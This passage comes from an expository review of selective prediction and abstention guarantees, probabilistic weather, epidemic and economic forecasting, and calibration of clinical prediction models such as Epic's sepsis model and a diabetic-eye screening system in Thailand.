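4. If that rate is below the target, lower the threshold to answer more cases. Otherwise raise it. Repeat, halving the range each time.

With 5,000 labelled cases, the search tries 13 thresholds, so each gets a thirteenth of the permitted chance of failure. Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the method on small photographs in ten classes, using a network that was wrong about 6.5% of the time. With a target error rate of 1% and a permitted failure chance of 0.1%, it answered 78.6% of new images and was wrong on 0.92% of those it answered. On a harder set of photographs, they guaranteed a 2% error rate while answering almost 60%, but counted an answer as right if the true label was among the network's five best guesses.

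Strict error-rate targets require a lot of data. Guaranteeing an error rate below 1% with 95% confidence takes 299 answered cases without a mistake, even for a single threshold fixed in advance. For 0.1%, it takes about 3,000. The guarantee also assumes that new cases come from the same distribution as the labelled ones.

### Errors per answer and errors per case

A system's overall chance of releasing an error is the error rate among its answers multiplied by the share of cases it answers. When the system in the example answers 60% of cases, it is wrong on 2% of its answers but releases an error in only 1.2% of all cases. A system that answers one case in a hundred and gets every answer wrong releases an error in only 1% of all cases.

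*Conformal abstention* applies conformal prediction's ranking argument to the decision to answer, but authors use the term for both kinds of guarantee. Terven and colleagues use it for a limit on the overall chance of a wrong answer, while *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) uses it for a limit on the error rate among answered cases. It is therefore worth asking which kind a "1% guarantee" refers to.

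The overall chance of giving a wrong answer is easier to control. With 999 labelled cases and a limit of 5%, a system can lower its confidence threshold for answering as long as it gives no more than 49 wrong answers on those cases. Even if the new case added another, there would be at most 50 wrong answers among 1,000 interchangeable cases, so the chance that the new case is one of them is at most 5%.

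This works because lowering the threshold can never reduce the number of errors. The error rate among answered cases can rise or fall, since each newly accepted right answer lowers it, as *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) explains. This rate is harder to certify because the number of answered cases is random, according to *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026).

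*Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (Bai and Jin, 2026) provides methods for both, and allows losses of any size between 0 and 1 instead of only right and wrong. The method for the overall loss uses labelled cases to compute a non-negative number *E* for each new case, such that *E* times the unknown loss *L* is at most 1 on average. The system answers only if *E* is at least 1/*α*. For every answered case, *L* is then at most *αEL*, so the loss from answered cases, averaged over all cases, is at most *α*.

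One recommendation is to limit the overall loss when there is a fixed budget for harm, and the loss per answer when users should receive only low-risk answers. The limit on loss per answer suits a clinician reading a released report, because the cases the system declined don't make that report any safer.

### Thresholds on new data

Terven and colleagues set their thresholds on TriviaQA, a collection of factual questions, and applied them unchanged to another collection, NQ-Open. With a threshold of 65%, at most 35% of released answers should be wrong.

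| Method | TriviaQA: answered | TriviaQA: wrong | NQ-Open: answered | NQ-Open: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own confidence, recalibrated | 40.2% | 23.0% | 21.2% | 63.2% |
| Separately trained judge | about 41% | 16.2% | 14.7% | 45.7% |

On NQ-Open, both methods scored worse than declining every question. Part of the shortfall came from strict grading, which marked some correct answers wrong because their wording differed from the reference. After Terven and colleagues corrected a sample of the grades, the trained judge came close to breaking even but showed no clear gain over declining every question.

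Rabanser and Papernot found that the ranking itself deteriorated as they distorted photographs more strongly, or when they moved a cancer detector to a different hospital system. Accuracy at each answer rate fell further below the ideal. Recalibrating on new cases can move the threshold, but it can't repair the ranking.

### Groups that gain less

Declining to answer some cases can raise a system's average accuracy while helping some groups less than others, or even lowering their accuracy. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) tested this on five datasets where models tend to rely on misleading cues. In one, models judged whether one sentence follows from another. When they answered half the cases instead of all of them, accuracy rose from 77% to 95% in the second-worst group but only from 65% to 75% in the worst. In a set of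 celebrity photographs, accuracy in the worst group fell as the system declined more often.

A model trained to find fluid around the lungs on chest X-rays can learn to detect the chest tube that doctors often use to treat it instead. The model then gives wrong answers with high confidence for patients who have fluid but no tube, the patients most likely to need a diagnosis. Raising the confidence required to answer removes low-confidence answers about these patients, including some correct ones, but keeps the high-confidence errors.

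Jones and colleagues found that abstention helped every group once they had trained models to be about equally accurate across groups without abstaining. This training requires group labels, which developers often lack.

Later work examines whether systems decline to answer more often for some groups than for others. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) warns that uncertainty is often concentrated in under-represented groups. In *The Margin Knows the Background*, Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026) applied one confidence threshold to three models that match images with text, aiming to answer 80% of cases. When they measured confidence as the gap between the two highest label scores, the answer rate for the least-answered group of bird photographs with misleading backgrounds was 13 to 22 percentage points below the overall rate. Using the highest score alone cut this shortfall to 4 to 6 points but raised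 the overall error rate by about 2 points. On a second dataset, the same change raised the worst group's error rate by 5 to 7 points and did little to improve one model's answer rates. Developers therefore have to test a confidence score on their own groups.

### Who takes the declined cases

A low answer rate harms a group only if whoever decides the group's declined cases does worse than the system would have. Chow's rule gives declining a fixed score of zero, but in practice the value of declining depends on how well that person does. In the example with 1,000 cases, suppose an expert decides the 100 hardest. If she gets 95 of them right, she and the system together get 95.3% of all cases right. If she gets only 50 right, the combined figure is 90.8%, which is worse than the system alone.

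*Learning to defer* takes the expert's accuracy into account when deciding whether the system should answer. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) gives the rule that maximises accuracy: defer when the expert is at least as likely to be right as the model's best answer. Under this rule, an expert with a 95% chance of being right on every case should also take the middle 300 cases, which raises the team's accuracy to 96.8% but quadruples her workload. A standard method gives the model an extra output for "defer" and trains it to be higher on cases the expert got right.

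Declining also takes up an expert's time. If declining loses *c* points, Chow's threshold falls to (*k* − *c*)/(1 + *k*). With *k* = 9 and *c* = 1, the system should answer when its probability of being right is above 0.8 instead of 0.9. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies experts with limited capacity. For them, the loss from declining changes with the queue, so a fixed threshold sends too many cases on busy days or too few on quiet ones.

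Experts' accuracy also varies over a day. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. Mou and colleagues' system tracks the expert's recent record and defers to the expert less often when that record worsens. The system beat standard methods on three tasks, but the experts were simulated. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) instead models accuracy as a function of accumulated workload and limits that workload.

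The cases a system declines may also be hard for people. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) showed 198 people wildlife photographs that a model had declined to classify and asked whether each contained an animal. Participants were right 58.4% of the time with no message and 61.9% when told that the model had deferred. On the images the model got wrong, they did no better than chance. Past volunteers had been right on about 96% of images in general, so a designer who used that figure would have greatly overestimated the team's accuracy.

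Telling people that a system has declined to answer doesn't always help them. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, gave 259 clinicians written cases of respiratory failure, which can have several causes at once. Without AI, clinicians missed 31% of needed treatments. When the system withheld its prediction for a condition and said so, they missed 42%, even though they had confirmed that a withheld prediction didn't mean the condition was absent. Unneeded treatments stayed at about 40%. The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness may explain part of the rise. In an exploratory comparison, missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such a tool and by 2 points among those who had.

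## The record in weather, epidemics and economic forecasting

The longest record of published probabilities comes from weather forecasting. In 1965 the US National Weather Service began adding a chance of rain to its public forecasts nationwide. Its forecasters had to commit to a number every day, and they soon found out whether it had rained. Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, reviewed American operational and experimental programmes and concluded that forecasters could use their own judgment to state such probabilities reliably, so that rain followed about as often as they said it would.

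The conclusion also applied to daily high and low temperatures. In experiments such as the one in Murphy and Winkler's *Credible Interval Temperature Forecasting* (1974), forecasters gave a range and said how likely they thought the temperature was to fall inside it.

### How an ensemble produces a distribution

Forecasters depend on computer models of the atmosphere to predict a storm several days away, and each run of a model gives one possible future. Small errors in the starting data can grow fast in some states of the atmosphere, so a model can do well for weeks and then fail completely. Palmer (2018), in *The ECMWF Ensemble Prediction System*, gives the example of the storm that struck southern England in October 1987, after which a BBC presenter asked the weatherman the next morning what use forecasters were if they couldn't predict the worst storm for centuries three hours ahead.

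In the 1980s, many researchers wanted to keep the single forecast and add an estimate of its likely error. Palmer thought this would be of limited use. In 1987, people would have learned that the forecast of a fairly quiet day was unreliable, but not that the alternative was hurricane-force gusts. An error estimate is enough for a river crest forecast, which can only be too high or too low, but a weather forecast can be wrong in too many ways for one number to describe.

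An *ensemble* is a set of model runs that start from slightly different conditions. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental organisation, has run one operationally since late 1992. Buizza and Hollingsworth (2002), in *Storm Prediction over Europe using the ECMWF Ensemble Prediction System*, describe the version of 1999:

1. Estimate the present state of the atmosphere from observations.
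2. Make 50 altered copies of it. The alterations are about as large as the likely errors in the estimate, and they follow the patterns that grow fastest over two days.
3. Run the model from the original and from each copy. In the altered runs, multiply the effect of processes too small for the model to resolve, such as clouds, by a random factor between 0.5 and 1.5.
4. Count the runs in which an event occurs. If a storm hits a city in 10 of 50 runs, its estimated probability is 20%.

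The random factor in the third step accounts for errors in the model itself. Without it, the runs were too close together by day 7 in the middle latitudes and by day 3 in the tropics. Larger changes at the start would have corrected the spread at day 7 but made it too wide before then. By 2016, the spread of ECMWF's runs closely matched the size of its forecast errors for a standard measure of the large-scale flow, while the British and American ensembles still had too little spread.

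Palmer writes that most forecasts for the coming days are reliable in this sense, but many seasonal rainfall forecasts are far from reliable. Some high-resolution ensembles for the next few hours have also been badly overconfident about heavy rain.

### Storm Lothar

On 26 December 1999, a small storm later called Lothar crossed France in less than 12 hours and caused severe damage. Buizza and Hollingsworth compared ECMWF's main single forecast with the storm's actual position and central pressure at noon that day.

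| Forecast issued | Error in central pressure | Error in position |
|---|---|---|
| 5 days ahead | No storm in the forecast | No storm in the forecast |
| 4 days ahead | 19.1 hPa | 225 km |
| 3 days ahead | 1.3 hPa | 366 km |
| 2 days ahead | 13.5 hPa | 406 km |
| 1 day ahead | 2.4 hPa | 175 km |

The forecast made two days ahead was worse than the one made three days ahead, so anyone following the forecasts would have had little idea what to believe. Of the 50 altered runs started two days ahead, six had a storm of about the right depth within 600 km of the true position, and another 16 had one between 600 and 900 km away. No run placed the storm within 300 km.

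Vahey and Wakerly's *Moving towards probability forecasting* cites a later analysis with modern methods, which found that the storm Lothar was very likely to miss land but had a significant probability of striking it. By that account, forecasters who expected a miss were right about the most likely outcome but still failed the public. If six of 50 forecast runs showed a strike, that would suggest a 12% chance, and a user whose protection costs 5% of the possible loss should act on it.

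A circle with a radius of 600 km covers much of western Europe, so the six runs could not have shown whether the storm would hit a particular town. One storm also cannot show whether 12% was the right probability, since events with a 12% chance sometimes happen. The ensemble did better with a larger storm that hit Denmark earlier that month. Two runs came within 600 km and 20 hPa of it five and a half days ahead, and 15 did in the forecast made two days later.

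The Danish storm appeared in different places in different runs, so averaging all the runs smoothed it away and left no sign of danger on the map.

### What ensembles are worth to different users

Palmer and Richardson measured the value of forecasts on a scale from 0, the value of knowing only how often an event usually happens, to 1, the value of a perfect forecast. They tested forecasts, made four and six days ahead, of more than 5 mm of rain in a day in Europe in the summer of 2014. The ensemble had more value than the single forecast at every cost-loss ratio, and the single forecast had no value for users with high or low ratios.

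The comparison is a little unfair to the single forecast, because users could turn it into probabilities by adding the spread of its past errors. Palmer and Richardson acknowledge that this helps but write that the ensemble is still better for forecasts several days ahead. Its advantage is that it shows which days are unusually uncertain.

Ensembles have also improved. Richardson reports in *Evaluation of ensemble forecasts* that temperature forecasts nine to ten days ahead are now as good as four- to five-day forecasts were in the late 1990s.

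Fifty runs are still few for a user with a very low cost-loss ratio. If an event has a 1% chance and the runs behave like independent draws from the true distribution, there is a 60% chance that none of them shows it. A user who should take protective action at a probability of 0.5% would then see a probability of zero. With 500 runs, the chance that none shows the event falls below 1%. Richardson notes that the Brier score hardly improves beyond 30 to 50 runs, although users with low ratios can gain a lot from more. A weather centre that judged its ensemble only by the Brier score might therefore stop adding runs too early.

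### Why AI forecasts came out blurred

Most of the first successful AI weather models learned from decades of past weather to minimise squared error. The best forecast under squared error is the mean, and the mean of several possible weather maps is often a map that could never occur.

Suppose a storm is equally likely to pass over a northern or a southern town, and will lower the pressure there by 40 hPa. A forecast that picks the northern town has a total squared error over the two towns of 0 if it is right and 3,200 if it is wrong, or 1,600 on average. A forecast of a 20 hPa drop at both towns always has a total squared error of 800. Training a model to minimise squared error therefore favours a forecast of two weak storms, even though a single strong storm is certain.

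Averaging also distorts quantities that depend on several variables. If the wind is equally likely to blow at 20 metres per second from the west or from the east, the average wind is zero, but the actual speed will be 20 metres per second. *GenCast* (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2023) found that GraphCast, an earlier AI model trained on squared error, strongly underestimated wind speeds for this reason.

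### Generative ensembles

GenCast, a weather model from the AI company Google DeepMind, draws possible futures from a distribution instead of predicting their average. It refines random noise step by step into a plausible weather map for 12 hours ahead, using the two previous maps. Repeating this 30 times produces a 15-day forecast, and starting from different noise produces another. Storms stay sharp in each forecast, and the uncertainty appears as differences between forecasts.

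Price and colleagues trained GenCast on weather from 1979 to 2018 and compared its forecasts for 2019 with those of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. Their main measure was the *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS), which adds up the Brier score over every possible threshold of a quantity. GenCast was significantly better on 97.4% of 1,320 combinations of variable, height and lead time. The spread of its runs usually matched the size of its errors. GraphCast, which was trained to predict the mean, was consistently overconfident even when run many times from altered starting conditions.

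GenCast also did better on extremes. For high temperatures that occur about once in seven years at a given place and season, and a cost-loss ratio of 5%, its forecasts one day ahead had 1.9 times the value of ECMWF's. For tropical cyclones and a ratio of 1%, its value was 11% higher one day ahead, 38% higher three days ahead and 106% higher five days ahead. Price and colleagues left rain out of the main results because they did not trust the rainfall data, so the results provide little evidence about floods.

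*Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025) introduced a faster method called FGN, which Google uses in its WeatherNext 2 system. The researchers trained four networks separately, and the differences between them represent epistemic uncertainty. Within each network, 32 random numbers vary the forecast to represent chance.

FGN is trained on the CRPS itself. In training, the network makes two forecasts for each case, *x*₁ and *x*₂, and when the outcome is *y* its penalty is

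½(|*x*₁ − *y*| + |*x*₂ − *y*|) − ½|*x*₁ − *x*₂|

The penalty is zero when the outcome lies between the two forecasts, and otherwise equals the distance from the outcome to the nearer forecast. If the true wind speed is 10 metres per second, two forecasts of 7 have a penalty of 3, while forecasts of 7 and 13 have none. Spreading the forecasts very widely doesn't ensure a low penalty, because the network draws both independently from the same distribution, and they would often land on the same side of the outcome, both far from it.

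On weather from 2023, FGN had a better CRPS than GenCast on 99.9% of targets, by 6.5% on average, and the spread of its forecasts stayed close to the size of their errors at every lead time. Its forecasts were more valuable than GenCast's for extreme winds and about as valuable for extreme heat. Its average cyclone track three days ahead was about as accurate as GenCast's two days ahead. The method still needs careful checking, because one of its four networks produced unstable forecasts during development and the team had to replace it.

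### Systems in use in late 2026

ECMWF began running an AI ensemble, AIFS ENS, alongside its physics-based one on 1 July 2025. It reported gains of up to 20% over the physics-based ensemble on many measures, though the AI ensemble has a coarser grid, at 31 km against 9 km. ECMWF's *AIFS ENS becomes operational* also reports poorer temperature forecasts high in the atmosphere. According to ECMWF's *Machine Learning Process for AIFS ENS*, the ensemble's individual runs don't have the smoothing found in the centre's single AI forecast, because the ensemble was trained with a version of the CRPS. A second version of AIFS ENS replaced the first on 12 May 2026.

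ECMWF lists as a known issue that its forecast spread is too wide on average for several variables, including temperature at an altitude of about 1.5 km between days 2 and 8. Because this makes the forecasts underconfident, users for whom protection costs little relative to the potential loss would tend to protect too often. That is usually the less harmful mistake when stakes are high.

Google DeepMind's model has been the most accurate available for hurricanes. The meteorologist Michael Lowry reported in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (2026) that, by 10 September, the model's 2026 track forecasts had beaten even the US National Hurricane Center's official ones in both the Atlantic and the Pacific. In October, conventional models first forecast that Hurricane Isaias would head towards south-eastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's model forecast from the outset that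 it would head towards the western Florida Panhandle, where it came ashore (Meszaros, *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*, 2026). These results measure the accuracy of a single predicted track, not whether places given a 10% chance of a hurricane are hit 10% of the time.

### Epidemics: the COVID-19 and influenza hubs

Epidemiologists have built a similar record much more recently. In April 2020, the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub began collecting weekly forecasts from research groups in one format, with quantiles for each prediction, and combining them. Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality in the United States*, counted more than 90 contributing groups. They evaluated 27 models that had forecast deaths regularly up to October 2021. Only about two thirds did better than a simple baseline that projected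 the latest weekly count forward. The combined forecast was the most consistently accurate.

Combining forecasts helps for a mathematical reason. Suppose one model gives an event a 20% chance and another gives it 60%. If the event happens, their Brier scores are 0.64 and 0.16, or 0.40 on average, while the average forecast of 40% scores 0.36. If it doesn't happen, the two scores average 0.20 and the combined forecast scores 0.16. Averaging improves the score by 0.04 either way, which is the variance of the two forecasts. It therefore helps most when models disagree, and does nothing when they all have the same error. For most of the period the hub used the median of the models' forecasts, which lacks this exact guarantee but limits the effect of one extreme forecast.

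Forecasting teams often made the same mistakes when the epidemic changed direction. Lopez, Cramer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*, examined about 9.7 million forecasts of weekly cases from 24 teams. During the growth phases of the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves, the 95% intervals contained the outcome less than half the time. Good average coverage over all weeks can hide such failures, which happen when hospitals most need to know how many beds to prepare. Deaths were easier to forecast because they follow cases by several weeks.

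Influenza forecasters can draw on previous seasons, but their results are also mixed. The FluSight project, run by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, collects forecasts of weekly hospital admissions up to four weeks ahead. *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting* (Mathis, Webber and colleagues, 2024) found that only 6 of 23 models beat a simple baseline in the 2021–22 season, and 12 of 18 did in 2022–23. The forecast that combined the models came second in the first season and fifth in the second, though the models that beat it would have been hard to pick in advance. Its 95% intervals became less reliable further ahead, and it performed worse when admissions changed quickly.

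### Economics: density forecasts and finance chiefs

Economists have the methods to publish full probability distributions, called *density forecasts*, but institutions have been slow to do so. After the 2008 financial crisis, Vahey and Wakerly found only a handful of central banks that used probability forecasting, including the Bank of England and Norway's central bank. Hardly any institution published the probability of a recession. Vahey and Wakerly blame the slow adoption on a lack of training, the risk of investing in methods tested mainly on American data, and standard models that assume bell curves and so provide little information about extreme events.

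Such forecasts have a modest record where they exist. Galbraith and van Norden (2012), in *Assessing GDP and Inflation Probability Forecasts Derived from the Bank of England Fan Charts*, found that the Bank's growth forecasts had little or no ability to predict periods of low growth beyond the current quarter, partly because statisticians later revised the growth figures.

Company executives have done far worse. *Managerial Miscalibration* (Ben-David, Graham and Harvey, 2013) used a quarterly survey that asked American finance chiefs to forecast the stock market's return over the next year. Each gave a low figure that they thought the return had a 10% chance of falling below, and a high figure that they thought it had a 10% chance of exceeding. The actual return should have fallen between the two figures 80% of the time, but across more than 13,300 forecasts over ten years, it did so 36%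 of the time. If returns followed a bell curve and the ranges were centred correctly, they would have needed to be about 2.7 times as wide to contain the return 80% of the time.

The executives did lower their bottom figure when markets were turbulent, but not by enough, and their intervals were least accurate in those periods.

All the executives surveyed in a given quarter were predicting the same return, and one-year returns measured every quarter overlap. Ten years of data therefore contain only about ten separate outcomes, and one crash can make thousands of intervals wrong at once. Such a large gap is still hard to attribute to bad luck, but the exact figure of 36% would probably have been different in another decade.

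### Why weather forecasters do better

Weather forecasters make hundreds of rain forecasts a year and soon learn whether their "30%" should have been "20%". A finance chief who makes one-year forecasts waits a year for each result and sees only a few dozen in a whole career.

The equations that describe moving air do not change from year to year, and a weather forecast does not affect whether it rains. In an epidemic, however, people who hear that infections are growing may stay at home, which makes the forecast wrong, and new variants and changes in testing alter the data. Investors also act on economic forecasts, and a financial crisis can change how banks and households behave afterwards.

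Weather forecasting supports this explanation, because its probabilities are less reliable where those conditions are missing. Seasonal rainfall forecasters get only a few cases a year, and errors in their models have months to build up. AI forecasts for several weeks ahead also have few cases to draw on. ECMWF's *AIFS-SUBS* (2026) describes an experimental model that forecasts up to six weeks ahead and matches the probabilistic skill of the physics-based ensemble from the second week on. Much of the skill at that range comes from large atmospheric events that occur only a few times a year. One year of forecasts was too little to test it, so ECMWF kept five whole years out of the training data.

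These conditions usually occur together, so it is harder to say which matters most. Influenza forecasting is a partial test, because forecasters get results every week and a new season every year. They still do badly at turning points, which suggests that fast feedback isn't enough when the process changes faster than the data can show it.

### Better probabilities and better decisions

Almost all this evidence concerns whether the probabilities were accurate. The figures for economic value come closer to measuring decisions, but they are calculated on the assumption that users know their cost-loss ratio, act exactly when the probability exceeds it, and lose nothing if they protected in time. Price and colleagues report 106% more value for GenCast's cyclone forecasts, but nobody has observed a government making better evacuation decisions because of them.

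Two days before the storm Lothar, ECMWF's computers had already produced several runs with a violent storm in the region, yet key weather institutes failed to issue timely warnings, as Vahey and Wakerly note. Forecasters had a probability they could have used, but no established practice of warning the public about an outcome they did not expect.

Ben-David, Graham and Harvey's survey of finance chiefs links bad probability estimates to real decisions. Executives who were overconfident about the stock market were also overconfident about their own companies' prospects, and their companies invested and borrowed more. This doesn't prove that the overconfidence caused those decisions, because a company that already wants to expand on borrowed money may prefer to hire a confident finance chief.

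## Calibration and referral in medical AI

Doctors often start a treatment once a patient's risk passes a stated probability, such as 10%. A model that only ranks patients from lowest to highest risk doesn't show who has passed it. Yet the *AUROC*, one of the measures developers report most often for clinical models, depends on ranking alone. It is the chance that a patient who has the condition gets a higher score than one who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, point out that the AUROC measures how well an ideally calibrated version of the model would do, rather than how well the hospital's actual model does. If a software error halved every probability, the AUROC would stay the same, but doctors using a 10% threshold would stop treating patients whose true risk was 15%.

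### Net benefit at a treatment threshold

In 2006, Vickers and Elkin introduced *decision curve analysis* to measure what a model is worth to doctors who act on it. The doctor first names a threshold probability, the lowest risk at which she would treat. This is the cost-loss ratio under another name. If she treats at 10%, she accepts nine unnecessary treatments for every necessary one, so each unnecessary treatment counts against the model by a ninth of what a necessary one counts for it. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* gives the formula:

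net benefit = sensitivity × prevalence − (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence) × *w*

Sensitivity is the share of sick patients the model flags, specificity is the share of healthy patients it does not flag, and *w* is the odds at the threshold, here 0.1/0.9, or 1/9.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a disease. A calibrated model gives 300 patients a risk of at least 10%, 80 of whom have the disease. The net benefit is 80/1,000 − (220/1,000)/9, or 0.056. That is as good as treating 56 sick patients in every 1,000 and no healthy ones. The table compares this model with two distorted copies, again with invented figures.

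| Policy at a 10% threshold | Sick patients treated | Healthy patients treated | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated model | 80 | 220 | 0.056 |
| Same model, probabilities halved | 50 | 70 | 0.042 |
| Same model, probabilities doubled | 90 | 360 | 0.050 |
| Treat everyone | 100 | 900 | 0 |
| Treat nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three versions of the model rank the patients identically. Halving the probabilities reduces the net benefit by about a quarter, and doubling them reduces it by about a tenth.

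As in any cost-loss decision, a prediction error does harm only if it moves a patient across the treatment threshold. Flores and colleagues therefore note that a model calibrated only near that threshold can be good enough for one decision. But doctors and patients disagree about how much risk justifies a treatment, so analysts plot the model's net benefit over a range of reasonable thresholds. These plots resemble the Murphy diagrams that meteorologists use.

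*Decision curve analysis*, a paper on confidence intervals for net benefit, compares two models that predict whether a biopsy will find prostate cancer. The Sunnybrook model ranks men better, with an AUROC of 0.67 against 0.61, but is somewhat miscalibrated. Older measures can't settle which model to use. Net benefit puts ranking and calibration on one scale, so a clinic can see which matters more at its own threshold.

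### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the patient's own organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, whose electronic record system is among the most widely used in the US, released a model to predict sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan, 7% of them with sepsis. The AUROC was 0.63, much worse than Epic had reported. According to a summary by Patient Safety Solutions, the model flagged 18% of patients but missed 67% of those with sepsis, and only 12% of flagged patients had it.

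Part of the gap came from different definitions of sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but identified sepsis from billing codes, which he considered imprecise.

In the Michigan figures, patients with an alert had about a 12% risk of sepsis, and patients without one had about a 5% risk. The alert could therefore change the right action only for someone whose threshold for acting was between those two risks. A nurse who would check any patient with a 2% risk should have checked everyone, and a doctor who required at least a 20% risk before starting a treatment should have ignored the alert.

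In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which hospitals can fine-tune on their own past patients. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the original, according to *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026). The study covered the scores that the new model gave in real use over 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems, all of which had fine-tuned it first.

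| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Alert score that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Scores at that level followed by sepsis during the stay | 13% | 26% | 14% | 24% |

The new sepsis model ranked patients by risk better than the old one at every site. The old model's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across the sites. But if Michigan used Emory's alert threshold of 37, it would catch fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases, and probably far fewer. The new model ranked patients best at MetroHealth, but its alerts were not the most reliable there because sepsis was rarest at that site.

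The score runs from 0 to 100 and reflects risk, so a busy doctor could easily read it as a percentage, which would overestimate the risk at every site. At Emory, sepsis followed only 14% of scores of 37 or more. The difference was much smaller at Michigan, where sepsis followed 13% of scores of 14 or more. Wong and colleagues plotted calibration for each site, but they put the plots in a supplement and focused the main results on ranking and alerts.

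A hospital using the model has to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that begins within the next 12 hours. The model's scores are also unreliable in the first hour of a stay, until a blood count comes back, so Wong and colleagues had to exclude 10% to 30% of sepsis cases. In effect, those patients get no usable prediction, as they might in a referral system, though nobody designed the model to work that way.

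These results come from prospective use, which makes them stronger evidence than a test on stored records. But the study counted a patient as septic only if doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics, and an alert can prompt those orders and so appear correct. Wong and colleagues found that sepsis rates stayed close to their earlier levels after the switch, which suggests that this effect was small. They did not test whether the alerts saved lives.

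### When the patients change

*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that validations of the original Epic sepsis model produced AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.83. Even when a model still ranks patients well at a new hospital, its calibration can fail just because the disease is more or less common there.

Suppose a calibrated model estimates a 20% risk of sepsis for a patient at Michigan. If septic patients have similar findings at Michigan and MetroHealth, and so do patients without sepsis, the same findings at MetroHealth mean a risk of about 8%. An analyst can calculate this by multiplying the patient's odds, 0.25, by the ratio of MetroHealth's overall odds of sepsis to Michigan's, 0.36. The AUROC wouldn't show that 20% is too high at MetroHealth, because it measures only how well the model ranks patients, and the adjustment doesn't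 change their order.

Flores and colleagues propose a score for models that will be used under such changes. The evaluator specifies how bad a false alarm is compared with a missed case, and the lowest and highest prevalence likely where the model is used. The score is the average net benefit over that range, assuming the model's probabilities are adjusted to each prevalence as in the sepsis example. The average weights prevalences evenly on the log-odds scale, so for a range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, prevalences above and below 1 in 1,000 get about equal weight.

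The calculation is a modified logarithmic score. The ordinary logarithmic score also averages over users and prevalences, but over a range far too wide for any clinic. Flores and colleagues cut off predictions at the edges of the stated range, so a model's score does not improve if it distinguishes a risk of one in a million from one in ten million when no doctor would act on either.

One illustration of the approach uses stored intensive care records and APACHE IV, a standard severity score that predicts death in hospital. The score's AUROC was noticeably higher for African American patients than for white patients, but its probabilities were badly miscalibrated for African American patients and almost perfectly calibrated for white patients. A hospital that checked fairness by AUROC would have wrongly concluded that white patients were getting the poorer forecasts. The sample is too small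 to be conclusive, since about 10% of the patients were African American and about 10% of all patients died.

The method assumes that a disease looks the same wherever it occurs and only its frequency varies. That is plausible for many diagnoses. Flores and colleagues say that outcomes that unfold over time often need a different approach. Their own example, death in hospital, is arguably such an outcome, so it is not an ideal test. The method also requires a fixed value for how much worse one error is than the other, because the formulas become unwieldy when that value is uncertain too.

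The same problem arises within one hospital over time, as when an infection becomes more common, a laboratory changes its tests, or a new clinic brings in sicker patients. Analysts call this loss of accuracy *drift*. If only the frequency of the disease has changed, the odds correction fixes the probabilities. Other changes require recalibration on recent local cases, but the model may have affected those cases. If an alert leads to early treatment and the patient stays well, the alert looks like a false alarm in the record. Wong and colleagues describe drift caused by clinicians' reactions as a widely recognised problem with no standard solution. Their own data cover between two and about seventeen months immediately after installation, which is too early to show how the scores' accuracy changes over the years.

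*Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction*, a 2026 review of models for intensive care patients with sepsis, found that fewer than half of the studies tested their model on outside data and that prospective tests were rare. Many studies relied on the same few public databases, so their results are less independent than the number of studies suggests.

### Eye screening in Thailand

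Diabetes can damage the retina, and the damage can cause blindness if nobody catches it early. Thailand had about 4.5 million patients to screen and 200 retinal specialists. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures away, and results could take ten weeks. Google built a system that reads the photographs within minutes. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed nurses using it at 11 clinics and described the study in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*.

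The developers had designed the system to reject poor photographs so that its answers would stay accurate. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in bad light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of the images, as MIT Technology Review reported in *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*. Patients with rejected images had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day. Some nurses were frustrated when the system rejected pictures in which they could see no sign of disease.

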